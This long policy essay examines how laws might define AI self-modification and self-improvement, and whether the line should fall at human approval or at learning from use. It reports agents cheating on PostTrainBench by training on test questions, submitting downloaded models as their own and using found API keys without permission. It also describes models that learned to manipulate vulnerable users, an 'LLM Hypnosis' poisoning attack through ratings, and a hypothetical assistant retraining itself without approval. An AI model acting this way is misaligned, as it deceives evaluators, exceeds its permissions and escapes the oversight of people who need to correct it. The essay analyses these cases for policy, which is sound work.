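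Costa tried the system on his own support work, over about 300 sessions and 80 instruction updates. That is fewer than four sessions per update, too few for the statistical gate to be of much use. If ratings typically vary by one star, then with four ratings before an edit and four after it, the average would have to rise by about 1.4 stars to pass. Human judgement probably did more of the filtering. Early on, Costa rolled back around a quarter of the proposed changes.

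Costa went from resolving 50 tickets a month working full time to 120 in the first month with the tool, working only mornings. For performance problems, the share of tickets on which the tool's first suggestions were good enough rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent. These figures come from one person measuring his own productivity, with no control group. They are also weak evidence about weight training, because Costa's preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not available for fine-tuning. He used GPT-4.1 for that stage in a second prototype, whose results he does not report separately.

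### Symbio: the model calls for training

*Symbio*, a small piece of free software for Apple computers, comes closest to a purely agent-initiated update. According to its project page, the agent runs a language model on the user's machine and trains a LoRA adapter there. The software saves a training example when the user corrects the agent, or when a command fails and the agent finds one that works. Training starts automatically after enough corrections. The base threshold is five, which the software adjusts to between two and 20 depending on how much training data it has and how serious the mistakes were.

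The model can also start a training run itself. In the middle of a conversation, it can call train_adapter, which continues training on the existing data, or retrain_adapter, which rebuilds the adapter from scratch, just as it would call a web search. By default, the software logs the call but does not ask the user first.

Symbio puts the model through a fixed set of tests, called the golden set, before and after each training run. These check, for instance, that the model can still give its own name, write tool requests in the right format and avoid repeating itself. If the new adapter fails a test that the old one passed, Symbio trains once more with extra examples aimed at the failed cases, and restores the old adapter if that doesn't help. This second attempt makes the tests somewhat less reliable, because a model that has just been trained to handle the failed cases may pass them without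 recovering the broader ability they are meant to measure.

Users can set "Train itself" to require their approval before each fine-tuning run or to block all runs. The software prevents the model from loosening its own restrictions.

The model still has little control over its training. It chooses when to start, but the software collects the examples, picks most of the settings, runs the tests and keeps or discards the result. The coding assistant in the earlier example, whose engineer was on holiday, did all of this itself. Symbio's page shows that anyone can install software that lets a model start its own training, but it isn't evidence that the model chooses good times to train. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the call to start training is the model's own act or that of a user who left the default setting in place.

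### Agents that fine-tune other models

Choosing training examples, settings and tests takes more skill than choosing when to train, and the best evidence that agents have this skill comes from experiments in which they train other models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one of four small base models, which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. The agent had to improve the model's score on a single benchmark, in a subject such as school mathematics or programming. It had ten hours on one GPU and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the test questions and fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied.

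In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that at first solved none of the test's programming problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training program and added a filter to keep out test questions. Its first training attempt, on about 203,000 examples, was too slow and hit a time limit, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and increased the batch size. After fixing a problem with a missing file and training once more, it submitted a model that solved 37.3 per cent of the problems. The work took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

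Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, raised the average score across all models and benchmarks from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The versions that the models' developers had trained as assistants scored 51.1 per cent. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the expected form. The untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when they were given a few worked examples first. But agents could beat the developers on a narrow target. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, against 67 per cent for Google's version, which was trained for a much wider range of uses.

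Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 4.52 to 36.48 per cent, while the developer's version scored 44.81. That closes 79 per cent of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, whereas Opus 4.6 had closed 36 per cent in March. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the March figure averages four base models.

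Rank and colleagues found that some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished assistant model and submitting it as their own work. Some agents also found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Another language model checked the runs for training on test data and for swapped models, and any run it flagged got only the base model's score. An update that an agent both started and approved would have no such outside reviewer unless somebody added one.

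Researchers are also automating the decision to train. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* describes a system that records which past updates worked and, before each new run, decides whether to reject the proposed update, try it on a small scale or train in full. It checks each time because an update that helped an earlier version of a model can harm a later one. In tests on Qwen3-4B, across financial reasoning, database queries and function calling, this check raised the average score by 2.63 points over a simpler way of reusing past results. A finished candidate must still pass a separate approval rule, also applied by software, before it replaces the current model.

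When Opus 4.6 trains Gemma, its own weights stay the same. If it damages Gemma, it can still detect the damage and plan the next run as well as before. An agent that has changed its own weights uses the changed weights to evaluate the result and plan the next update. A mistake in one round could therefore make the agent worse at detecting mistakes in the next. Improvements could build on each other in the same way, as in recursive self-improvement.

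An agent that can fine-tune other models can easily apply the same skill to itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of practice tasks in which agents fine-tune models, and records how they do it. Researchers can then train an agent's own base model on these records of its work on other models, to make it better at training models, although the agent does not start that update.

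An agent that updates itself usually trains an adapter or a copy while its current weights remain in use. The agent changes only when the new weights take over its work. Suppose the coding assistant fine-tunes a separate open model on its 1,000 sessions and then redirects users' requests to that model. Users now receive answers from weights that the assistant trained and put into service, but a rule that covered only changes to an agent's own weights would not apply, because the assistant's own weights have not changed.

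## The case for a line at who starts and approves the update

On one view, an update is self-modification when the model starts it and nobody approves the result. A law based on this view would allow the engineer's update in the coding assistant example but prohibit the assistant's own update during the engineer's holiday. Several scientists, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed similar wording. They disagree about how much a person has to do, and about whether to restrict what an AI system does or what it is able to do.

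### "Explicit human approval and assistance"

The clearest wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, lists five red lines, one of which is that an AI must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The engineer's update had both approval and assistance, because the engineer ordered it and did most of the work, while the assistant's update had neither.

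IDAIS requires both human approval and human assistance, and the distinction matters when a person and the model share the work. Suppose the assistant picks the sessions and settings, then waits for the engineer to read a short summary and click a button. The engineer has approved the update, but IDAIS does not define assistance, and a click may not count. If it does count, requiring assistance adds nothing to requiring approval. If it doesn't, a person has to do part of the work, so no AI could carry out an improvement alone even with permission.

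In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that AI developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together, from finding ideas to running experiments. They consider this safer than self-improvement and easier to achieve. They propose it as a research goal, not a legal duty, but it gives some idea of what assistance could mean.

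The IDAIS rule also covers what a system is "able to" do. Under a literal reading, the assistant crosses the line as soon as it has unrestricted access to the training service, before it trains anything. The company could comply by removing that access or by making the service require a key that only staff hold. An inspector could check this by telling the assistant to start a run and seeing whether the service blocks it. IDAIS would require developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

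The red line extends to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". It would cover an assistant that trains a separate open model and sends its users to it, if the new model is about as capable as the assistant. It would not cover Claude Opus 4.6 training the much weaker Gemma. The word "improve" leaves another gap, since an update that only made the assistant more willing to write malicious code would not obviously be an improvement.

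### What a system can do and what it did

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal used both kinds of wording in one US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which was still a proposal in February 2026. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially show the "capacity to independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers AI that could easily be modified to have all of these characteristics.

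The coding assistant is far from superintelligent, so the definition would not apply to it. Even if it did, the phrase about capacity would only separate assistants that can reach the training service from those that can't. It would not separate the engineer's update from the assistant's, because the assistant has the same access, and so the same capacity to retrain itself, in both cases.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario mostly by conduct. The definition includes a system that "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization", departs from its operators' rules, or works beyond the scope they intended. The engineer's update fits none of these descriptions. Whether the assistant's update does depends on what the company had allowed. If staff had reserved training runs for themselves, the assistant broke a rule. If they had connected it to the training service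 so that it could retrain itself, it stayed within its intended scope, although nobody approved that particular run.

Neither definition forbids anything. The bill would require developers of systems that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would estimate how likely loss of control is and suggest rules to Congress.

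A rule about capacity can take effect before any harm, but it is hard to show that a system lacks an ability. An agent without a key may find one, as some agents did in the PostTrainBench experiments. A rule about conduct gives a court a definite event to examine, but only after the new weights exist.

### "On their own": Khanna and Bengio

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Stan relied on CNBC's account of a summary and had not seen the bill. As of early December 2026 no text appears to be public, so the actual wording may differ.

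Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". Almost every update has some human input. In the holiday update, some came from the users who accepted the assistant's code and some from the engineer who gave it access to the training service, so a court that read the phrase literally would have to allow the update. "On their own" describes that update better, but in Stan's sentence the phrase may apply only to changes in objectives and controls. Recursive self-improvement would then be illegal even if a person approved every step.

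It is also doubtful whether a single update is recursive. An adapter trained on 1,000 sessions may make the assistant write better code without making it better at preparing the next adapter. IDAIS's wording covers one such update, while Khanna's may not apply until the assistant has made several, each building on the last.

In a television interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna defines recursive self-improving AI as AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and "can train itself", and says that nobody can build it yet. But Symbio's model can already start its own fine-tuning. Khanna presumably means something much more powerful, and his bill would have to specify what.

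Under Khanna's plan, the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a government agency approves the activity. An agency might approve a self-updating assistant once, as a type of product, and the assistant could then install hundreds of updates that no one had examined. IDAIS's phrase "explicit human approval" also doesn't specify whether a person must approve each update or can approve all of them in advance.

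Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called for a narrower ban in the same month. BOL News reported that he wants to prohibit fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own and could end up beyond meaningful human oversight. The engineer's update is clearly outside this ban. The assistant's update was autonomous, but the ban would cover it only if the new weights were also more capable and threatened oversight.

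The word "fully" makes Bengio's ban easy for companies to accept. OpenAI says fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, and Anthropic says its systems cannot yet build their successors independently, so neither would have to stop anything it currently does. A company that later came close to the line could perhaps comply by adding one human step. But Bengio also calls for treaties and institutions in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, where he compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons.

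### *A Narrow Path*: no exception for approval

The campaign group ControlAI goes further than the others. *A Narrow Path*, its plan for preventing human extinction by AI, sets the condition that no AI should improve other AIs. Human approval does not lift the prohibition, but ControlAI would allow trivial help, such as correcting typos in a programmer's code. According to *The Direct Institutional Plan*, also by ControlAI, the group has drafted bills for the UK and the US.

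When a critic called the condition too onerous, ControlAI replied that it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. The training program would stay lawful because programmers wrote it. The critic answered that the definition still covers nearly every useful AI system, because developers find the weights of systems like ChatGPT by optimisation. Both points seem right. The definition excludes most software, but the condition would stop a language model from doing much of the work it already does in AI development.

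The table shows how each proposal applies to the two pure cases and to a shared case, in which the assistant prepares the update and the engineer approves it.

| Proposal | Engineer does everything | Assistant does everything | Assistant prepares, engineer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Allowed | Forbidden, as is the ability to do it | Allowed if the engineer's part counts as assistance |
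| Hawley and Blumenthal | No incident | An incident if the company had not authorised it | No incident |
| Khanna, as reported | Allowed | Forbidden if it counts as recursive | Probably allowed |
| Bengio, as reported | Allowed | Forbidden if the result is more capable and threatens oversight | Allowed |
| *A Narrow Path* | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the assistant's part was more than trivial |

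The proposals agree about the engineer's update but disagree about the shared case, which is likely to become common as agents get better at training models. ControlAI objects to the AI doing the work even if a person approves it, while under the other proposals a person's decision can make the same work acceptable.

### Why a person's decision might matter

One reason to draw the line here is responsibility. When the engineer orders a run and approves the adapter, a court knows whom to ask about the tests and the decision to go ahead. Khanna's bill would create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards or logging, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Such penalties depend on what somebody knew, and if the assistant installed the adapter while everyone was away, perhaps nobody knew about it. The company could then blame the engineer who granted the access, and the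 engineer could blame the firm that supplied the model.

However, lawmakers could assign responsibility without asking who started the update. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, developers include anyone who owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run", so the owner would remain answerable after the holiday update. Owner liability may be enough to compensate people harmed by an update, and it gives the company a reason to be careful.

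A duty to approve adds a person who must consider each update before it reaches users. It also creates an offence that does not depend on harm, so an inspector would need to prove only that no authorised person had approved the holiday adapter, not that it was dangerous. This argument supports a rule about who approves an update better than a rule about who starts it, because the person who accepts the finished weights can answer for them regardless of who began the run.

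A person can also decline to proceed. An automatic test stops an update only for reasons its designers anticipated, while a reviewer can object to something unexpected. Cursor's staff did so when they noticed that Composer was avoiding edits, a change that a program with no threshold for it would have missed. But a reviewer who accepts every checkpoint without examining it adds little.

Waiting for a person also slows the process down. Suppose that each update makes an agent 0.1 per cent better at preparing the next one. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, an agent could complete 1,752 rounds in a year:

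1.001^1752 ≈ 5.8

With one approval a week, it would complete 52:

1.001^52 ≈ 1.05

In the first case the agent becomes almost six times as good at the task, and in the second only about 5 per cent better. Real gains would be less regular, but the difference shows how much the delay can matter when improvements build on each other.

The delay works only if a person must also authorise the start of each run. If the agent needs approval only for release, it can train a checkpoint, use it to prepare the next, and complete 33 rounds before the weekly meeting. It then submits the last checkpoint, and the year's gains are almost the same as without approval. A strict version of the rule would therefore require a person to order each run as well as accept each result.

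This line would also keep ordinary model development lawful. Developers could still train on users' chats and retrain models to fix faults, as Cursor did when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. A broader rule would prevent such repairs. The Sanders-Casar bill, for instance, would pause all training, modifying and fine-tuning of covered systems, regardless of who starts it, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

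Drawing the line at who starts and approves the update would still affect some current software. Cursor would need a person to authorise each five-hour cycle, if nobody does so already. CLaaS and MetaClaw would need the user's approval before each update, unless the law accepted permission the user gave during setup.

Supporters also argue that the rule targets what people fear most, improvement that nobody ordered. An opinion article in Common Dreams warns of self-improvement "without humans in the loop". Its writer also co-wrote an interview study in which 20 of 25 AI researchers named automated AI research and development among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But a company could have AI systems do nearly all of its research while a manager starts every run and approves every model, so a rule about approval would address only part of the researchers' concern about automation.

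Seventeen of the 25 researchers also expected AI systems with such capabilities to remain inside the companies that build them. A rule that required approval only before public release would therefore miss the systems that worry these researchers most. To cover them, the rule would have to apply to any new weights a company uses, including those that only its own research agents use.

### Drexler: improvement without an agent that changes itself

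*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written several years before current language model agents existed, argues that AI could speed up its own development without any agent that rewrites its own weights. Drexler observes that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. If developers can automate any of these tasks, he argues, they can eventually automate all of them, with each improved tool helping to produce the next.

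Drexler calls the resulting arrangement comprehensive AI services. Separate systems each provide a service, and one such service is developing new ones. A company gathers data from many copies of a product, trains an improved version centrally, tests it and sends it out. This is close to how companies now retrain their models. Drexler's example was Tesla, which pooled the driving experience of its cars instead of leaving each car to learn alone.

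The advantage of pooling grows with the number of copies, N. The time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls to 1/N of what a single copy would need, and each copy's share of the training cost falls by the same factor. Suppose the coding assistant encounters a rare fault once in 10,000 hours of work. A single copy running day and night would encounter it about once in 14 months, while 10,000 copies would together encounter it about once an hour. If the company corrects the fault promptly, only about one copy in 10,000 encounters it.

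Drexler's argument supports drawing the line at who starts the update because it suggests that society would lose little by forbidding agents to retrain themselves. Central retraining lets systems learn faster, spreads the cost and leaves time for tests before release. Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to build self-modifying general agents. Cursor's loops, which learn from a very large number of users at once, fit his argument well.

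There would still be some loss. Pooling helps most when many copies do similar work. MetaClaw and Symbio adapt a model to one person's habits, and Symbio does so on the user's own machine. Someone who does not want to send private records to a developer cannot benefit from central training on those records. For that person, requiring an approval button may be more reasonable than a ban.

Drexler's argument also shows the limit of this line. The company behind the coding assistant could use one AI system to pick training examples, another to write training code and another to run tests. An engineer would start each run and explicitly approve each release, and none of these systems would change its own weights. But if each release makes the systems better at preparing the next one, the company has recursive improvement even though a person approves every round. Drexler expected this kind of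 automation to increase progress per unit of human effort with no obvious upper bound.

Only waiting for people's decisions would slow the process, and Drexler thought developers could largely avoid that delay. He distinguished three roles for people. In participation, they act inside the research process and may slow it down. In guidance, they set objectives and judge results. In monitoring, they watch the process and intervene if something looks dangerous. He argued that guidance and monitoring are enough for basic AI research, because new algorithms and tools need not affect the outside world directly. A rule that a person must start every run would require participation, which Drexler considered optional.

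Drexler's separation between research and its effects is less convincing for the loops that companies now run, such as Cursor's training of Composer, where development and use are parts of the same cycle. Drexler himself warned that companies can merge the levels he describes. He gave the example of a reinforcement-learning system that has read and write access to the internet and the objective of moving money into certain accounts. Such a system might crash a power grid to raise the value of a bet against a company. He also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents.

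Drexler also observes that when new code automatically replaces old code, people tend to call the process self-modification if they find it convenient to regard it as internal to the system. This makes any rule that uses the word "itself" hard to apply. In the holiday case, the assistant uses a separate training service. If "the system" means the assistant, it has changed itself with the help of a tool. If it means the company's whole pipeline, including the timer, the reward and the training program, then any fully automatic loop changes itself, even when the language model inside it did not initiate the update. IDAIS does not define "AI system", so its red line may or may not cover automatic retraining on a timer.

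### Limits that leave human involvement open

Some recent calls to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) do not mention human approval. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. Repeating a request by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, he wants countries to press companies to limit RSI until researchers have made it safe, but he does not specify how much a person would have to do for an activity to fall outside the limit. Khanna's principles for a treaty between the US and China, as reported in EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, include a "global pause on RSI" and do not specify this either.

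A call for political pressure does not need the precision of a statute, but without a definition of recursive self-improvement, it is unclear whether a company would have to change anything. If the term includes any use of AI to build better AI, the limit would affect companies whose models already write training code, even where engineers approve every run. If it means only improvement without human involvement, OpenAI and Anthropic could say they are not doing it.

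The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests filling the gap another way, by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. An activity could exceed its threshold even if an engineer had approved it.

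## The case for a line at learning from use, whoever starts it

The argument for drawing the line at learning from use is that a model's answers help determine the data that later change its weights, whether an engineer, a timer or the model starts the run. A person can start and approve every update and still not notice where the series as a whole is heading. This line would cover both the engineer's update of the coding assistant and the assistant's own update during the holiday.

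Someone who prefers a line at approval can reply that companies train on deployment logs so routinely that a line at learning from use would catch most commercial retraining. They can also reply that when such training has gone wrong, the people who controlled the release found the fault and reversed it. The evidence supports this second reply much better in some cases than in others.

### How the loop works

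For a chatbot that learns from user ratings, one round of the loop has five steps:

1. The current version answers users' questions.
2. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company logs the answers and the ratings.
3. Staff or software turn the log into training data.
4. Training makes well-rated kinds of answer more common.
5. The company releases the new version, whose answers fill the next log.

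Training on a fixed collection of textbooks has no such loop, because the textbooks stay the same however the model changes. With deployment logs, a habit that users reward slightly in one version appears more often in the next version's log, where they can reward it again. The model does not need a goal for this to happen, and it does not need access to the training service, as the invalid tool calls of Cursor's Composer showed.

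### A slight preference over many rounds

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers. Users press thumbs up on 55 per cent of the flattering answers and 50 per cent of the plain ones. Each month an engineer trains a new version to imitate the answers that users approved.

Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are flattering and 900 are plain. Users approve 55 of the flattering ones and 450 of the plain ones, so flattery makes up 55 of the 505 training examples, or 10.9 per cent. If the new version imitates the examples faithfully, it will flatter users 10.9 per cent of the time. With p for the share of flattering answers, each round gives

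p_next = 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.50(1 − p))

The pattern is easier to see in the odds, the number of flattering answers for each plain one. These start at 1/9, and every round multiplies them by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1:

odds after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.1^n

| Rounds of training | Flattering answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 42.8 |
| 30 | 66.0 |

Flattery passes 50 per cent in round 24, after two years of monthly updates or five days at Composer's pace of one update every five hours. The growth comes from collecting a new log from each new version. If the engineer reused the first month's log every time, flattery would stay at 10.9 per cent.

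The share never rises by more than 2.4 percentage points in a single round, so a release test that compared each version with the one before it and allowed a rise of three points would pass every version. If the test instead compared each version with the original, the fourth would fail. The people who control the release can therefore catch this kind of drift only if they measure flattery and keep an old version for comparison.

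Real training is more complicated, because users may tire of flattery and companies usually combine several rewards. A modest change in the mix of rewards can reverse the direction of the drift. Suppose a reward for accuracy would, on its own, multiply the odds of flattery by 0.95 each round, so that flattery slowly died out. If the company adds user ratings, which on their own would multiply the odds by 1.1, and the two effects multiply, the combined factor is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 and flattery grows.

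### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to the handling of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because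 users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company put more of the blame on the ratings, or at least on how it used them. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

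Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests, which generally looked good, and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also served as a reward in training. If users rate flattery too highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and testing with the same ratings makes that change look like an improvement. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company launched the update despite a few testers' doubts, and later described that as the wrong call.

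Staff then monitored the model in use. By Sunday 27 April they could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This episode supports the reply about reversal well. OpenAI had kept the earlier version and restored it within about four days of completing the release. The episode gives less support to the claim that the people in charge find such faults, because they released the model despite hearing the testers' doubts and recognised the problem only after the public had the model. The fault was also sudden and conspicuous. If flattery had risen by one percentage point a month, one weekend of monitoring would probably not have revealed it.

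The episode suggests that user ratings can push a model in a direction its developer does not want. It involved a single update, or one turn of the loop, so it does not show that flattery grows from round to round. OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good.

### When a few users can reward the wrong thing

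In the flattery example, all users had the same mild preference. Williams and Carroll (2024) studied what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in simulations of practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning good ratings, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

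Such a model is hard to catch by sampling. If a reviewer reads 50 conversations at random, the chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so more than a third of such reviews would find nothing, however bad the behaviour. User ratings would not help either, because the manipulated users are the ones who press thumbs up. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery partly through feedback from users, and that route would be much less useful here.

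Williams and Carroll used simulated users and 2024 models, and no company had released the trained models, so their experiments include no case of staff finding and reversing a harm in a deployed model. The researchers knew where to look for harm because they had designed the vulnerable users themselves. A company would have to work out which of its users were vulnerable and test the model on conversations like theirs. Williams and Carroll were also guarded about two obvious remedies, continuing safety training alongside the user feedback and having other language models filter out problematic answers.

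Users can also manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that requires only the ability to write prompts and rate answers. The attacker writes instructions that make the model produce the wanted answer some of the time, at random, and then rewards that answer when it appears. This lets users teach the model something new even though they can only reward or punish answers it produces itself.

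Suppose an attacker wants the coding assistant to recommend a harmful software package. The attacker tells it to pick at random between that package and a well-known safe one, then presses thumbs up when it picks the harmful package and thumbs down when it picks the safe one. If the company trains on these ratings, the assistant may start recommending the harmful package to people who never gave it such instructions. *LLM Hypnosis* found measurable effects from only hundreds of examples, and the effects persisted when ordinary users' feedback diluted the attacker's.

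A few hundred examples would be a large share of the coding assistant's 1,000 sessions. They might matter much less among a popular chatbot's ratings, unless the harmful package is so obscure that hardly any other ratings relate to it.

A rule about who starts the update would not help against this attack. The engineer could select the logs, start the run and approve the result, all in good faith, and still install what the attacker wanted. The reply about reversal holds, since the engineer could restore the old checkpoint, but only after learning of the attack, and an ordinary test suite doesn't cover a package that nobody has reason to suspect. The attack also doesn't need to build up over many rounds. It is evidence that data from use can be dangerous in a single update, which is a somewhat different argument from the one about the loop.

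### Traits in data that do not mention them

Reading the logs before training might protect against the attacker's coin-tossing instructions, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that it would not catch. A follow-up paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), describes the procedure. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it generate unrelated text, for instance by continuing number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on this text alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", though its training data never mentioned cats.

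Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B.

Developer retraining is similar, because an earlier version writes the answers in the log and a later version learns from them. Suppose one of the coding assistant's business customers instructs it to promote the customer's products. The developer removes every mention of those products from the logs and trains on the remaining code. The next version might still pick up some of the preference. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used data that researchers generated for the purpose, not the mixed logs of a real product.

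The follow-up's title gives its conclusion, that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. If so, the risk mainly affects systems that learn through adapters, including the coding assistant in the example, CLaaS, MetaClaw and Symbio. Cursor, by contrast, adjusts all of Composer's weights. The implications for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results are less clear, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains those models.

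Subliminal learning partly supports the reply and partly undermines it. Inspecting logs is a weaker check than it appears, because a person who reads the training data cannot find a trait that the text does not mention. But a person who asks the finished model about animals can find the trait quickly. This favours testing the new checkpoint over restricting its training data, provided the tester thinks to ask about the trait. Nobody had to reverse anything in this case, because the researchers knew the trait from the start.

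### The AI Act's duty on feedback loops

The European Union already has a rule about such loops. Article 15 of its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loop with suitable countermeasures.

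Software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, shows how this can happen. An employer interviews the applicants at the top of the list, and the software learns from the people the employer hires. If it underrates graduates of one college, few of them get interviews and few are hired, so the next version has even less evidence in their favour. The employer could weaken this feedback loop by interviewing some applicants at random, whatever their rank.

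For the flattering chatbot, the company could take half of each round's training examples from a fixed set in which 10 per cent of the answers are flattering. The formula then becomes

p_next = ½ × 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.50(1 − p)) + ½ × 0.10

and flattery levels off at about 11 per cent instead of taking over. The company still learns from its users, and the engineer still starts each run. A duty to control the loop can thus remove most of the danger in this example without a ban on learning from use.

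The duty applies whoever starts an update, but it covers only biased outputs from high-risk systems. A coding assistant or general chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty would probably not have applied to GPT-4o in April 2025. The meaning of "continues to learn" is also uncertain. The phrase plainly fits software that updates its weights in service. It fits less well when the developer trains a new version in its own data centre every month and leaves it fixed until the next release, even though the feedback loop can be just as strong. A recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, leaves the same doubt. It gives the risks from systems that continue to "learn", in quotation marks, as one reason for monitoring after sale.

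The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment did not change the text of Article 15.

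### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closer to the language of self-modification. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers must have an independent body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", or the same kind of system built into a machine. An example could be a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand. The law covers assemblies with moving parts and the equipment that belongs to them, so it does not apply to chatbots.

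The Regulation never defines "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a system that learned before sale and has stayed fixed since. Intertek (2025), a company that offers AI testing and would gain business from a broad definition, thinks it does, because a trained model's behaviour comes from learning, whenever that learning took place. Mahler (2024), a law professor, ties the term to self-learning in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. Mahler's practical concern is a robot whose learning takes it beyond the limits of the risk assessment made before sale, which cannot happen with a fixed model.

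The law's own explanation does not resolve this. According to the recitals, as published by the Council of the EU, the special assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving" that its makers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed neural network can no longer learn, which suggests that it is exempt, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, which suggests that the exemption doesn't cover it. The recitals justify the assessment by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a fixed network can be just as opaque and dependent on data as one that keeps learning.

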